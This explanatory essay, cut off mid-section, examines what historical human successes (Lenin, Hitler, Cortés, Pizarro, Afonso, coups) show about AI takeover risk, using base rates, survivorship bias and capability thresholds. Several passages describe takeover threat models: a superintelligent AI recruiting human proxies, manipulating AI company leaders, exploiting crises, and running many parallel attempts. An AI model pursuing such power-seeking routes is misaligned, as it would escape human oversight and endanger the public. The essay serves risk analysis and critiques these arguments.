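# Rare human successes as evidence about AI threats: possibility, probability and repeated attempts

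## What does it mean to measure an AI threat against a human success?

A human-benchmarked threat estimate is an estimate of how dangerous an AI system is, based on comparing it with a person or group that did, or tried to do, the same harmful thing. The comparison may be with a dictator, a coup leader, a conquistador or a terrorist organisation. No AI has taken over a country, so people look to the nearest human cases to judge whether one could and how capable it would have to be.

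The simplest version of the argument is that a human being once took over a country, some future AI will be at least as able as that person, and so that AI could take over a country. The main difficulty is that "could" is ambiguous. It can mean only that nothing rules the takeover out, or that the AI would have a good chance of succeeding. People on both sides of the debate switch between the two meanings, often within a paragraph.

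### An argument about dictators

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, is a clear example. It recounts a conversation between the writer and a friend who doubted that an AI could talk its way into power. The friend argued that there is mostly an efficient market for power. In finance, an efficient market is one where easy profits vanish quickly because many traders are already looking for them. Similarly, many able people already compete for power, so whoever finds an opening soon meets rivals. He added that a computer can be hacked suddenly, but people notice strange events, adapt to new tactics and push back.

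The writer answered by pointing to powerful dictators from history: "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) In this scenario, an AI picks a human proxy, or more realistically several, and helps them take over a nation. The writer does not expect events to go this way and thinks an AI would have much quicker routes to power. The writer uses the dictators to set a minimum for what an ASI could do: "we know it is possible because humans have done it".

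Much of the post deals with objections. One is that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte never fully took over, since other people and the political economy still limited what they could do. The writer replies that twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. This much power would be enough for an AI that wanted to build what it needed to stop depending on humans. AI surveillance would also help a future dictator control subordinates.

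The objection from luck is more serious. Perhaps these men happened to live at moments that magnified their influence, and nobody can steer into such a position on purpose. To this the writer has several replies:

- People can destabilise a stable society, and a good deal of Leninism is advice on how to do it.
- Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and an AI could also fail for years and wait.
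- AI will probably bring crises of its own, mass unemployment for example.
- An open, calculating desire for supreme power is rare in the population and much less rare among dictators, which suggests that the dictators were doing something right.

The writer concedes that "most with such ambitions fail", but answers that an AI could back a portfolio of many proxies, then give more support to those who make progress.

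The writer thinks an AI would find willing proxies, and cites cases of "AI psychosis", in which heavy chatbot users began to act in ways at odds with their earlier behaviour, sometimes ruinously. The heads of AI companies would be the first targets. An AI would gain enormous reach by controlling a company whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and chat with close to a billion people.

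Readers of the post raised three doubts that the examples of dictators do not resolve. One suggested that superhuman persuasion may arrive late, because persuading others has long affected reproductive success and evolution has therefore selected for it much more strongly than for mathematical ability. Another asked what an AI would do with power if it could persuade anybody but could not yet run a civilisation without people. A third observed that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more contenders will compete for power and it may spread out, which is the friend's market argument again.

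*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defends a related position more fully. It argues that a long causal chain separates gains in AI capability from effects on society, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. If that is right, an actor's success depends on more than ability, and comparing abilities leaves out the other factors.

### Possibility and probability

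A success like Lenin's can support two claims. The possibility claim is that some actor with human abilities can take over a country under some conditions. The probability claim is that an actor of capability *c* succeeds with probability *s* in one attempt under stated conditions.

A single genuine case proves the possibility claim, however many other attempts failed, but it doesn't show how often success happens. The probability claim also requires specifying who the actor is, what resources and opponents the actor has, what counts as an attempt, and how many attempts fail. A list of successful dictators provides almost none of this information.

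The friend in San Francisco said that the market for power was *mostly* efficient, which leaves room for exceptions, just as the stock market leaves room for the occasional investor who grows rich. His claim is best read as saying that *s* is low, not that a takeover is impossible, so Lenin is no counterexample to it. The luck objection rightly shifts the argument to probability. The replies are then that planning raises *s*, greater intelligence raises it further, and a large portfolio makes up for any remaining shortfall. All of these may well be true, but none follows from the fact that Lenin existed. The point about the traits of dictators is the best of the replies, since it is at least evidence that something other than chance mattered, but it doesn't establish how much. A trait that multiplies a person's chance of seizing power by ten may only raise it from one in ten thousand to one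 in a thousand.

Even if a rare human success is taken only as evidence that something is possible, it doesn't automatically show that an AI could do it. Lenin had a party, a native language, a body that could stand on a platform, and a country that was losing a war. An AI with the same intellect but none of these would be in a different position. The LessWrong post uses human proxies to fill this gap, so the argument for possibility is about as strong as the case that an AI could recruit and direct them.

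The premise that an AI will be "at least as able" also needs its own evidence, and some now exists for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI shifted people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.5. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that the work included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people over four experiments.

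These results make it hard to argue that AI must remain less persuasive than skilled humans. However, they concern text conversations about policy issues and charitable giving, and changing an answer on an attitude scale does not show that a person would join a conspiracy. The researchers counted every conversation, including those that changed nobody's mind, so they could report an average effect, which cannot be calculated from Lenin's success alone.

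### Attempts, base rates and reference classes

The probability reading relies on a few terms that sound simpler than they are.

An *attempt* is one try at the feat, with a beginning and an end at which somebody could record success or failure. Hitler led a failed putsch in Munich in 1923 and became chancellor in 1933. His record is one success in one try if his whole career counts as a single attempt, or one in two if the putsch counts separately from the later campaign. Lenin's years of failure raise the same problem. Either way of counting is defensible, but anyone who applies the resulting rate to an AI has to count the AI's attempts in the same way. A success rate for careers that lasted decades cannot be used as the success rate for an AI operation that lasts a week.

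A *reference class* is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as comparable, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian lists 200 people who tried to seize power in some period and finds that 10 succeeded. The base rate is 5 per cent. If 40 of the 200 commanded troops, and 8 of the 10 successes were theirs, the base rate is 20 per cent among commanders and little more than 1 per cent (2 in 160) among everyone else. An AI commands no troops, but a proxy acting for it might, so the analyst has to judge which class the AI belongs to. The historical record can't settle that question, and the estimate is sixteen times higher if the AI is classed with the commanders than if it is classed with everyone else.

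A base rate is also different from a particular actor's success probability *s*, because it averages over everyone in the class, whatever their ability or luck. An AI much more capable than the typical member would have a higher *s*, but how much higher depends on how much ability, rather than circumstance, determines the outcome.

### Where the capability threshold goes

AI companies and governments have to turn such judgments into rules, usually by setting *capability thresholds*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines these as levels at which access to a model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. The paper also predicts that thresholds will shift over time, because society's infrastructure adapts as AI improves. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations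 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common approach in leading AI developers' safety frameworks, even though risk usually depends on both likelihood and severity.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which limit how likely a given harm may be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A rule that no such failure be possible would ground every aeroplane. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then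 rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

A capability threshold can therefore sit at the point where success becomes possible or at the point where it becomes likely, and the two can be far apart. Most large harms require a series of stages. For cyberattacks of this sort, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on success in the earlier ones. If a plan has ten stages, an actor who gets through each one half the time completes the plan about once in a thousand tries. To complete it half the time, an actor must get through each stage about 93 per cent of the time. Both actors can complete the plan in the sense that the LessWrong post's argument requires, but a government facing a single attempt would treat them very differently.

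A human success helps to locate the lower of these thresholds. Lenin took over Russia, so the least capability that can suffice, in conditions as favourable as his, is no greater than his own. His success doesn't rule out that a takeover would be likely only with far more capability than any human has had.

Published threat assessments often use the lower threshold. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, says in *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* that takeovers of this kind "become possible" once AIs have the capabilities it lists. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks from its models, the main thresholds are "critical capability levels". Google sets these by tracing the foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. An earlier version of the framework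 described Google's choice of levels as conservative.

This is a sensible place for an alarm, because a model that lacks the minimum should not be able to contribute substantially to the harm. Google accepts the risk from such models for roughly that reason. Likelihood matters mostly at a later stage, when Google assesses whether its safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, and it may consider past incidents as evidence. The two stages are not completely separate, since the exploratory level for harmful manipulation, the one closest to the LessWrong scenario, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm depends on probability.

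When a model crosses a minimum-capability threshold, there is reason for alarm, but this doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, just as Lenin's success doesn't show that an AI as able as Lenin would probably succeed. Still, a regulator who waits to act until success is likely accepts the risk from every earlier attempt that had a small chance of success.

The number of attempts matters a great deal, and an AI differs from any dictator in how many it may get. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm from the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, and they note that AI can raise any of the three. A single model can run as many copies at once, so a method that rarely works may eventually work for one of them. But the copies share a developer who can shut them all down, so one detected failure may end every copy's attempts. The LessWrong writer relies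 on the existence of many copies in proposing a portfolio of proxies, but sets aside the risk of a shared shutdown in supposing that an AI, like Lenin, can go on failing for years until its opportunity comes.

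## What can be inferred from one known success when the failures are uncounted?

Lenin's success proves that the feat is possible and that, in those conditions, it required no more capability than he had. This is only useful if we know how capable he was. People tend to credit famous winners with exceptional ability, partly because they won. If Lenin was an ordinary politician with good timing, the feat requires less ability than people suppose, and others of modest ability can occasionally manage it. Luck therefore strengthens the claim that success is possible, because more actors have some chance, but weakens the claim that it is probable, because none of them can count on winning.

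### The chance that somebody succeeds

Suppose that *n* actors each make one attempt, that every attempt has the same success probability *s*, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

This is the right likelihood to use when somebody searches history for a success and finds one. The searcher would have cited whichever actor had won, so the observation is only that at least one of the *n* actors succeeded. If the searcher had instead picked Lenin in 1900, before anyone knew the outcome, and then watched him win, the likelihood would be *s*.

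| Success probability per attempt (*s*) | Chance of a success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.99996 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

In 1,000 attempts, a feat that works half the time and one that works once in a hundred tries are both almost certain to succeed at least once. A known success is therefore no reason to prefer one rate to the other. An analyst who initially gave equal weight to success rates of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001 would, after learning of at least one success, assign a probability of about 48 per cent to each of the first two and a little under 5 per cent to the third.

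When *s* is small, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is very close to 1 − e^(−*ns*), which depends only on the expected number of successes, *ns*. If *ns* is 1, the chance is about 63 per cent. If *ns* is 0.1, it is just under 10 per cent, and if *ns* is 0.01, about 1 per cent. A success is therefore strong evidence against rates well below 1/*n* and hardly any evidence against higher ones. This is hard to use if nobody knows *n*, because ten attempts at 10 per cent each and ten thousand attempts at 0.01 per cent each are about equally likely to produce at least one success.

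Counting the failures can change which success rate the same success supports. Suppose the analyst learns that exactly one of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. A rate of 0.5 would have produced about 500 successes, so it is effectively ruled out. The chance of exactly one success is about 0.04 per cent if the rate is 0.01, and about 9 per cent if it is 0.0001. The evidence now favours 0.0001 over 0.01 by about two hundred to one, whereas before the count it favoured 0.01 by about ten to one.

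### How able is a known winner?

The formula gives every actor the same chance. In practice actors differ, and anyone who uses a winner as a benchmark for AI needs to know how able the winner was. Imagine that 1 per cent of the people who attempt some feat are highly able and succeed 10 per cent of the time, while the other 99 per cent succeed 0.5 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 people who try, 1,000 are highly able, and 100 of those succeed. Of the remaining 99,000, 495 succeed. That makes 595 winners, of whom 100 are highly able. By Bayes' theorem:

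P(highly able, given success) = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.17

Winning here raises the probability that an actor is highly able from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, but highly able actors are so rare that most winners are still ordinary. If a randomly chosen winner tried again in the same conditions, the chance of success would be about 2.1 per cent, three and a half times the average for everyone who tries. The same figure applies to an AI whose capability matches that of a typical known winner, although the phrase "as able as someone who did it" suggests near-certainty.

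The result depends heavily on how rare high ability is. If 10 per cent of those who tried were highly able, about 69 per cent of the winners would be. So the calculation can't show that any particular dictator was merely lucky, and two historians who agree about everything in his career can still disagree about his ability if they disagree about how common high ability was among the people he competed with.

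Ability may not explain who wins, even when all the finalists are highly able. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1977 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which each round of selection removes the least skilled candidates. The survivors are all very skilled but nearly alike, so chance decides among them. The model largely fitted data on the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents, whose chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary from one individual to another. The last few rivals for control of a country have usually come through many such rounds. If the losers were about as able as the winner, ability at that level did not make winning likely.

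*Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016), a review of research on luck in management, found evidence that people recognise bad luck in failures but don't necessarily recognise good luck in successes. Yet luck contributes a lot to both the best and the worst results in many commercial settings, according to Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy*. A failed coup by a gifted general is therefore also only weak evidence that an AI of similar ability would fail.

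### What the missing failures hide

These calculations included the failures. Historical accounts often leave them out, and Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, examined how this distorts the lessons people draw. Organisations learn from other organisations, but they can observe only those that survived after a large fraction of the original population was eliminated. Books and the business press then concentrate on the most successful survivors. Denrell's main result is that risky practices may appear to improve performance in such a sample even if they are unrelated to performance in the full population.

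Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn £1 million a year, while half of 100 bold firms earn £2 million each and the other half earn nothing and close. Average earnings are £1 million in both groups. An observer who arrives later finds 100 cautious firms earning £1 million each and 50 bold ones earning £2 million each, and concludes that boldness doubles earnings. Denrell argued that, for similar reasons, observers of existing firms will rate unreliable, uninformed practices above reliable, informed ones, and concentrated bets above diversified ones.

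In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) traces the idea to a seminar on entrepreneurs who had started several companies. The presenter described them as unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics. It struck Denrell that people also need those traits to fail spectacularly, because a bad project loses a great deal of money only if somebody sticks with it and persuades others to fund it. Lenin's persistence through his years of failure is ambiguous in the same way, because many revolutionaries persisted just as long and died in exile or prison.

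A similar problem affects the LessWrong post's point that a desire for supreme power is more common among dictators than in the population. Some of that difference must arise because people who don't want supreme power seldom try to get it. Testing whether the desire makes an attempt more likely to succeed would require comparing dictators with people who tried to become dictators and failed, among whom the desire may be just as common.

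Authors who write only about successes also choose which feature of those successes to write about, as *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out. It is usually possible to find a feature that a handful of successes share, or a handful of successes that share a chosen feature. In the paper's example, four of the five successes in a story have a certain feature, but only six of the 17 successes overall have it, and in the full population the feature is associated with failure. In the same way, someone who thinks persuasion is the route to power can list orators who gained power, and someone who thinks armed force is the route can list generals who did.

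Lifchits and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment to see whether such stories change what people do. Participants bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a college dropout, had built a start-up worth more than a billion dollars, and they earned a $1 bonus if the founder they picked had done so. Beforehand, one group saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated. Another saw the same five companies with founders who had dropped out, which was possible because companies such as Spotify had one founder of each kind. A third group saw no examples.

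The researchers told participants that there were plenty of examples on the other side, and excluded from the analysis anyone who failed questions checking that they understood this. People who saw dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who saw graduates were. Most reported medium to high confidence, and many wrote causal explanations for a pattern that the researchers had created by choosing the names. The stakes were tiny and the subject was business, so the size of the effect wouldn't carry over to a security analyst reading about coups. But the finding suggests that a disclaimer such as "of course, most who try this fail" may do little to correct the impression that a vivid success leaves.

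### Can a bigger success mean less ability?

In the luck-and-skill calculation, winning always raised the probability of high ability, even if only to 17 per cent. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that a better result can instead indicate lower ability. In their model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, performance depends on merit and on the strength of a reinforcing mechanism, such as word of mouth, that amplifies early good or bad luck. Performers differ less in merit than in the strength of this reinforcement. The very highest results therefore come mostly from performers with strong reinforcement and a lucky start, and those just below the top have the highest expected merit.

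The same thing can happen in politics. Imagine 1,000 ambitious politicians in stable countries and 1,000 in collapsing ones, with 100 highly able people in each group. In the stable countries, 40 of the able politicians and 18 of the others become ministers, and nobody becomes a dictator. In the collapsing countries, small early advantages grow into large ones, and 6 of the able and 36 of the others seize full power. About 69 per cent of the ministers are highly able, but only 14 per cent of the dictators are. Ability helps in both places, but the main thing we can infer about someone who became a dictator is that he lived in a collapsing country, which is the objection from luck in the LessWrong post.

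Popular music provides some evidence of this pattern. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit could expect their next single to reach only 40th to 45th place on average. Acts that had reached 22nd to 30th place had the best predicted rank for their next single. A record company that signed only the biggest stars would therefore have paid for luck that wouldn't last.

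In a 1991 model by March, which Liu and Tsay also describe, firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different means and variances, and only the top performer wins. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. The winner of a very large field has therefore probably taken a large gamble, and somebody who copied its method would usually lose. A longer series of tests does not necessarily help to identify skilled competitors either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

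Lenin was ready when the war gave him an opening, but there is similar reason to doubt that this showed good judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed that an accurate prediction of an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. When a revolution comes, somebody who expects one every year will have predicted it better than a more careful forecaster who judged it unlikely.

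Liu and Tsay accept that imitating the most successful is often sensible, because they may be better than others as well as luckier. The reversal at the top occurs only where luck or reinforcement varies more than merit, which is not the case in every field. Very unequal results don't show which kind of field one is looking at. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, note that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value, and then ask whether anyone can identify future top performers in advance. That is also the right test for conquerors and coup leaders, because an observer can pick winners beforehand only if something observable about their ability or situation made them more likely to win.

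### When a success is strong evidence

If only one actor ever tried a feat and that actor succeeded, the result is evidence about the probability of success. A success rate of 0.5 makes the result 50 times as likely as a rate of 0.01 does, and 5,000 times as likely as a rate of 0.0001 does. An analyst who initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). That chance is two thirds after one success in one attempt, but about 0.2 per cent after one success in 1,000 attempts.

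The first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, succeeded, and there had been no uncounted failures before it. It was therefore reasonable to infer in August 1945 that a second state with the same materials and design would probably succeed. We can seldom be as sure how many takeovers have been attempted. Plotters abandon their plans or go to prison before outsiders hear of the plot, so a short list of known attempts may only mean that the records are poor.

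Several successes are also much stronger evidence than one. With 1,000 attempts and a success probability of 0.0001, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5 per cent, but the chance of at least two is only about 0.5 per cent. Two wins by the same person are likewise much stronger evidence of ability than one. In the earlier example, one winner in six was highly able, but about 80 per cent of people who succeeded in two independent attempts would be highly able.

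It matters a great deal whether successes are independent. A general who has taken one province can use its treasury and soldiers to attack the next, so his second victory is partly a consequence of his first. Different people may also win at about the same time because they face the same weak opponent or share the same advantage. The conquistadors' victories in the Americas may be an example. Such a cluster is still good evidence that success was likely in those conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the winners' personal ability was responsible, or that others could repeat the feat against a different opponent.

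A detailed record of how a success happened can make up for a small number of cases. The ten-stage plan in the previous section succeeds about once in a thousand tries if each stage has an even chance of working. Suppose the archives show that eight stages were routine, meaning that many other people had done them reliably in other settings, and that only two were in doubt. If those two have even chances, the whole plan works about one time in four. The analyst can reach this estimate from a single success, but only with evidence about how each stage went for other people.

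Plans, letters and orders written before the outcome are better evidence than memoirs and other accounts written afterwards, especially if they set out what the actor expected each step to achieve. Liu and Tsay warn that a successful person's history often contains something distinctive that others can use to build a plausible but untrue explanation. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly.

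It is even possible to learn something about probability from successes alone. Lifchits and colleagues show that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, then success is more probable with the feature than without it. The relation is:

P(success, given the feature) = P(success) × P(feature, given success) / P(feature)

In the previous section's example of 200 people who tried to seize power, commanders of troops made up 20 per cent of those who tried and 80 per cent of those who succeeded. These two shares are enough to show that commanders succeeded at four times the average rate. Calculating their probability of success also requires the base rate, which was 5 per cent, so the probability for commanders was 20 per cent. The sample of successes must also be representative, and the few famous names in a typical argument about AI are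 not.

Researchers can estimate how often rare events succeed without studying every failure in detail. Lifchits and colleagues cite work by King and Zeng on methods that deliberately collect many successes, add a small random sample of the failures, and correct the estimates for the imbalance. These methods are more efficient than simple random sampling when successes are very rare. To estimate a success rate for coups or conquests, a historian would need only a fair sample of the failures and a reasonable estimate of how many there were, in addition to the data on successes.

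## How often did people who attempted such feats succeed?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an influential argument about AI takeover based on three European commanders of the early sixteenth century who defeated much larger states with very few men. The post was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI. Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he based the post on Wikipedia articles and read several histories afterwards. It is a good place to start counting because, unlike most arguments of this kind, it includes a claim about how many others tried and failed.

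### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlan. He talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. Then he had to march back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him and was twice the size of his own. An uprising in the capital drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule, and took the city.

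Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. The emperor let him approach because Pizarro promised to come in peace. Pizarro ambushed the emperor's retinue, took the emperor hostage, later killed him, and then governed through puppet rulers. The Spaniards spent decades putting down rebellions and fighting one another before they gained full control in 1572.

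Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers and several times against enemies who had more cannon. He wanted to control trade and did not try to rule the empires behind the ports.

Kokotajlo was answering people who think nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. He had heard versions of this from Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, and from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As he summarises their view, an AI would have to start with the resources of a major country or grow much faster than everyone else for some time. He later named one form of it "The China Argument": China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would need to be far more capable than any person.

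The conquistadors had far less power than that. Their weapons were better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, they knew little about the places they invaded, and they kept betraying one another. Kokotajlo thinks they won by combining somewhat better technology with better strategy and diplomacy. In his account, a conqueror doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies who help win the next battle, and rivals change sides when they expect the conqueror to win. By the final siege of Tenochtitlan, about 99% of Cortés's soldiers were local.

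This is a good answer to the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else, but it doesn't show that a small force with a modest advantage will usually win. Kokotajlo's post concludes that such conquests are "occasionally possible", but in the comments he writes that a tiny group can have "a good shot" at taking over a large region, and that a small group can sometimes do so "reliably". To support the stronger claims, he would need to know how many similar expeditions failed.

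### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked three conquerors who beat long odds from the many in history. He replied that all three came from one small part of Europe within a few decades, and that dozens of less famous conquistadors also did well, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. He had also tested the idea in a small way. Knowing only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a similar story elsewhere at about the same time, went looking, and found Afonso. He also argued that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes", because no other American state was as large as the two that Cortés and Pizarro defeated, and the Portuguese had only the Indian Ocean in which to attempt something similar.

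The successful prediction is some evidence that Spain and Portugal had an unusual advantage in this period. But he was looking for another success, and given enough expeditions, he would probably have found one whether half of them succeeded or only one in twenty. Only the last point, about failures, is direct evidence about the success rate.

At a talk in June 2020, a listener asked Kokotajlo whether any conquistadors had failed. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he guessed that "a half dozen to a dozen parties" had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He said this very nearly happened to Pizarro and Cortés too. If the guess is right and we count those parties as failures, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes among eight to fourteen expeditions, a success rate of 14 to 25 per cent.

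Histories of the period describe several such failures. The numbers below are the usual rounded ones, and the chroniclers disagreed about some of them.

- Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 colonists to the coast of what is now Georgia or South Carolina in 1526. He died within months, and only about 150 of them returned.
- Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Four of them reached Spanish Mexico, eight years later.
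- Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and spent three years looking for a rich kingdom to seize. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually got to Mexico.
- Pizarro made two earlier voyages. Hunger and fighting turned him back from the first, in 1524–25, with about 80 men. On the second, in 1526–28, he took about 160, and at one point only thirteen were willing to stay with him. He came home with evidence that the Inca Empire existed but without having conquered anything.

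De Soto's failure is the most informative of these because it suggests that experience and equipment were not enough to make conquest likely. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In Florida he had more than three times as many men as Pizarro had taken to meet the Inca emperor, with similar weapons, and he also took local rulers hostage.

With the two victories included, the list has seven attempts, of which two, or 29 per cent, succeeded. That isn't a proper base rate, because the list covers only famous victories and disasters and leaves out many smaller ones, but it is enough to show that failure was common.

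Kokotajlo can reasonably reply that most of these men failed because they never found an empire. He was asking what happens when a small force confronts a large state, and Narváez and de Soto never confronted one comparable to the Aztec or Inca empires. Whether to count them depends on what we are estimating. It makes sense to leave them out when estimating the chance that a few hundred Spaniards could defeat an empire after reaching it. But we have to include them when estimating the chance that an ambitious Spaniard setting sail in the 1520s would end up ruling an empire, because he couldn't know beforehand whether he would find anything worth ruling. A centralised empire may also be easier to capture than a region with many independent chiefs, since a conqueror who holds the emperor can give orders through him. If so, counting only the small forces that met an empire limits the sample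 to easier targets.

Afonso's record also looks less perfect if we count each port separately. The defenders of Calicut repelled a Portuguese attack in 1510 and wounded him. He captured Goa that year, lost it within months, and captured it again. The post describes his plan as complete by 1513, but that year he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515. Both were among the plan's most important ports. He won more often than he lost, and against strong opponents, but the Portuguese had many chances to fail in the Indian Ocean and failed several times.

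### How much did disease matter?

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the future of AI, objected to the post on different grounds. He argued that the main cause of the American conquests was Old World disease, above all smallpox, to which Europeans had acquired immunity and Native Americans had not. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his designated heir in the 1520s and set off the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan before the final siege and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Barnett attributed the difference to Africans' immunity to the diseases that destroyed American societies.

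Barnett accepted that small groups with little military advantage can take over large areas, but he rejected the idea that small military or strategic advantages are "by themselves often sufficient". This is close to the distinction between possibility and probability. If an epidemic was the main cause of the conquests, then they show what a small force can do to a society that is already collapsing, and an AI with a modest strategic advantage over a healthy society would be in a different position. Barnett thought the cases were better evidence about the danger of pandemics.

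Kokotajlo made two main replies:

- Afonso had no help from disease, so it can't have been necessary for conquests of this kind.
- Even if disease killed 90 per cent of the population, the survivors still vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. A force that could otherwise have conquered a region 10,000 times its size could still, on his rough numbers, conquer one 1,000 times its size when the region was in chaos. Civil wars and other upheavals are common enough for this to matter.

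Barnett answered that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. He also argued that a state that loses 90 per cent of its people becomes more than 90 per cent weaker. The dead include commanders, officials and farmers, many survivors are ill or caring for the sick, and people who don't know what causes the disease may blame one another. Kokotajlo accepted another commenter's summary of the disagreement, which was that Kokotajlo equated a 90 per cent loss of people with roughly a 90 per cent loss of power, while Barnett thought the loss of power was more like 99.9 per cent.

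Later in the exchange Kokotajlo made a better point about timing. Smallpox struck the Aztecs after Cortés had entered the capital, captured the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs, so disease can't explain how he got that far. Kokotajlo also thought that the death toll by the time of the conquests was nearer 50 per cent than 90, since later epidemics caused many of the deaths. He suggested the Black Death as a comparison, and predicted that small bands of outsiders had mostly not taken over European states afterwards. He was right about the large kingdoms, but the comparison is imperfect because the plague also killed the Europeans' neighbours and rivals, whereas smallpox mostly spared the Spaniards.

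Commenters also disputed whether the technological gap was modest. One quoted a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. The historian thought that any one of germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined infantry would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage, and that no other ship in the Indian Ocean could beat a Portuguese warship. When a similar point about armour came up in his talk, Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times. The size of the gap matters for any comparison with AI. If the historian is right, the conquests were quite likely to succeed, but only because the invaders had a very large advantage. That advantage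 was smaller, and presumably so was the chance of success, if Kokotajlo is right about the armour and the narrow escapes.

Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but after reading three long histories he withdrew it and wrote that his original claims had been correct. That reading gives his view on disease more weight than it had in 2020, and the timing of the smallpox epidemic supports him on Mexico. He is less convincing on Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro. Neither he nor Barnett tried to count failed expeditions, so their argument about disease could not have settled how likely such conquests were.

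### Coups

Researchers have counted coups far more carefully. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) records 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

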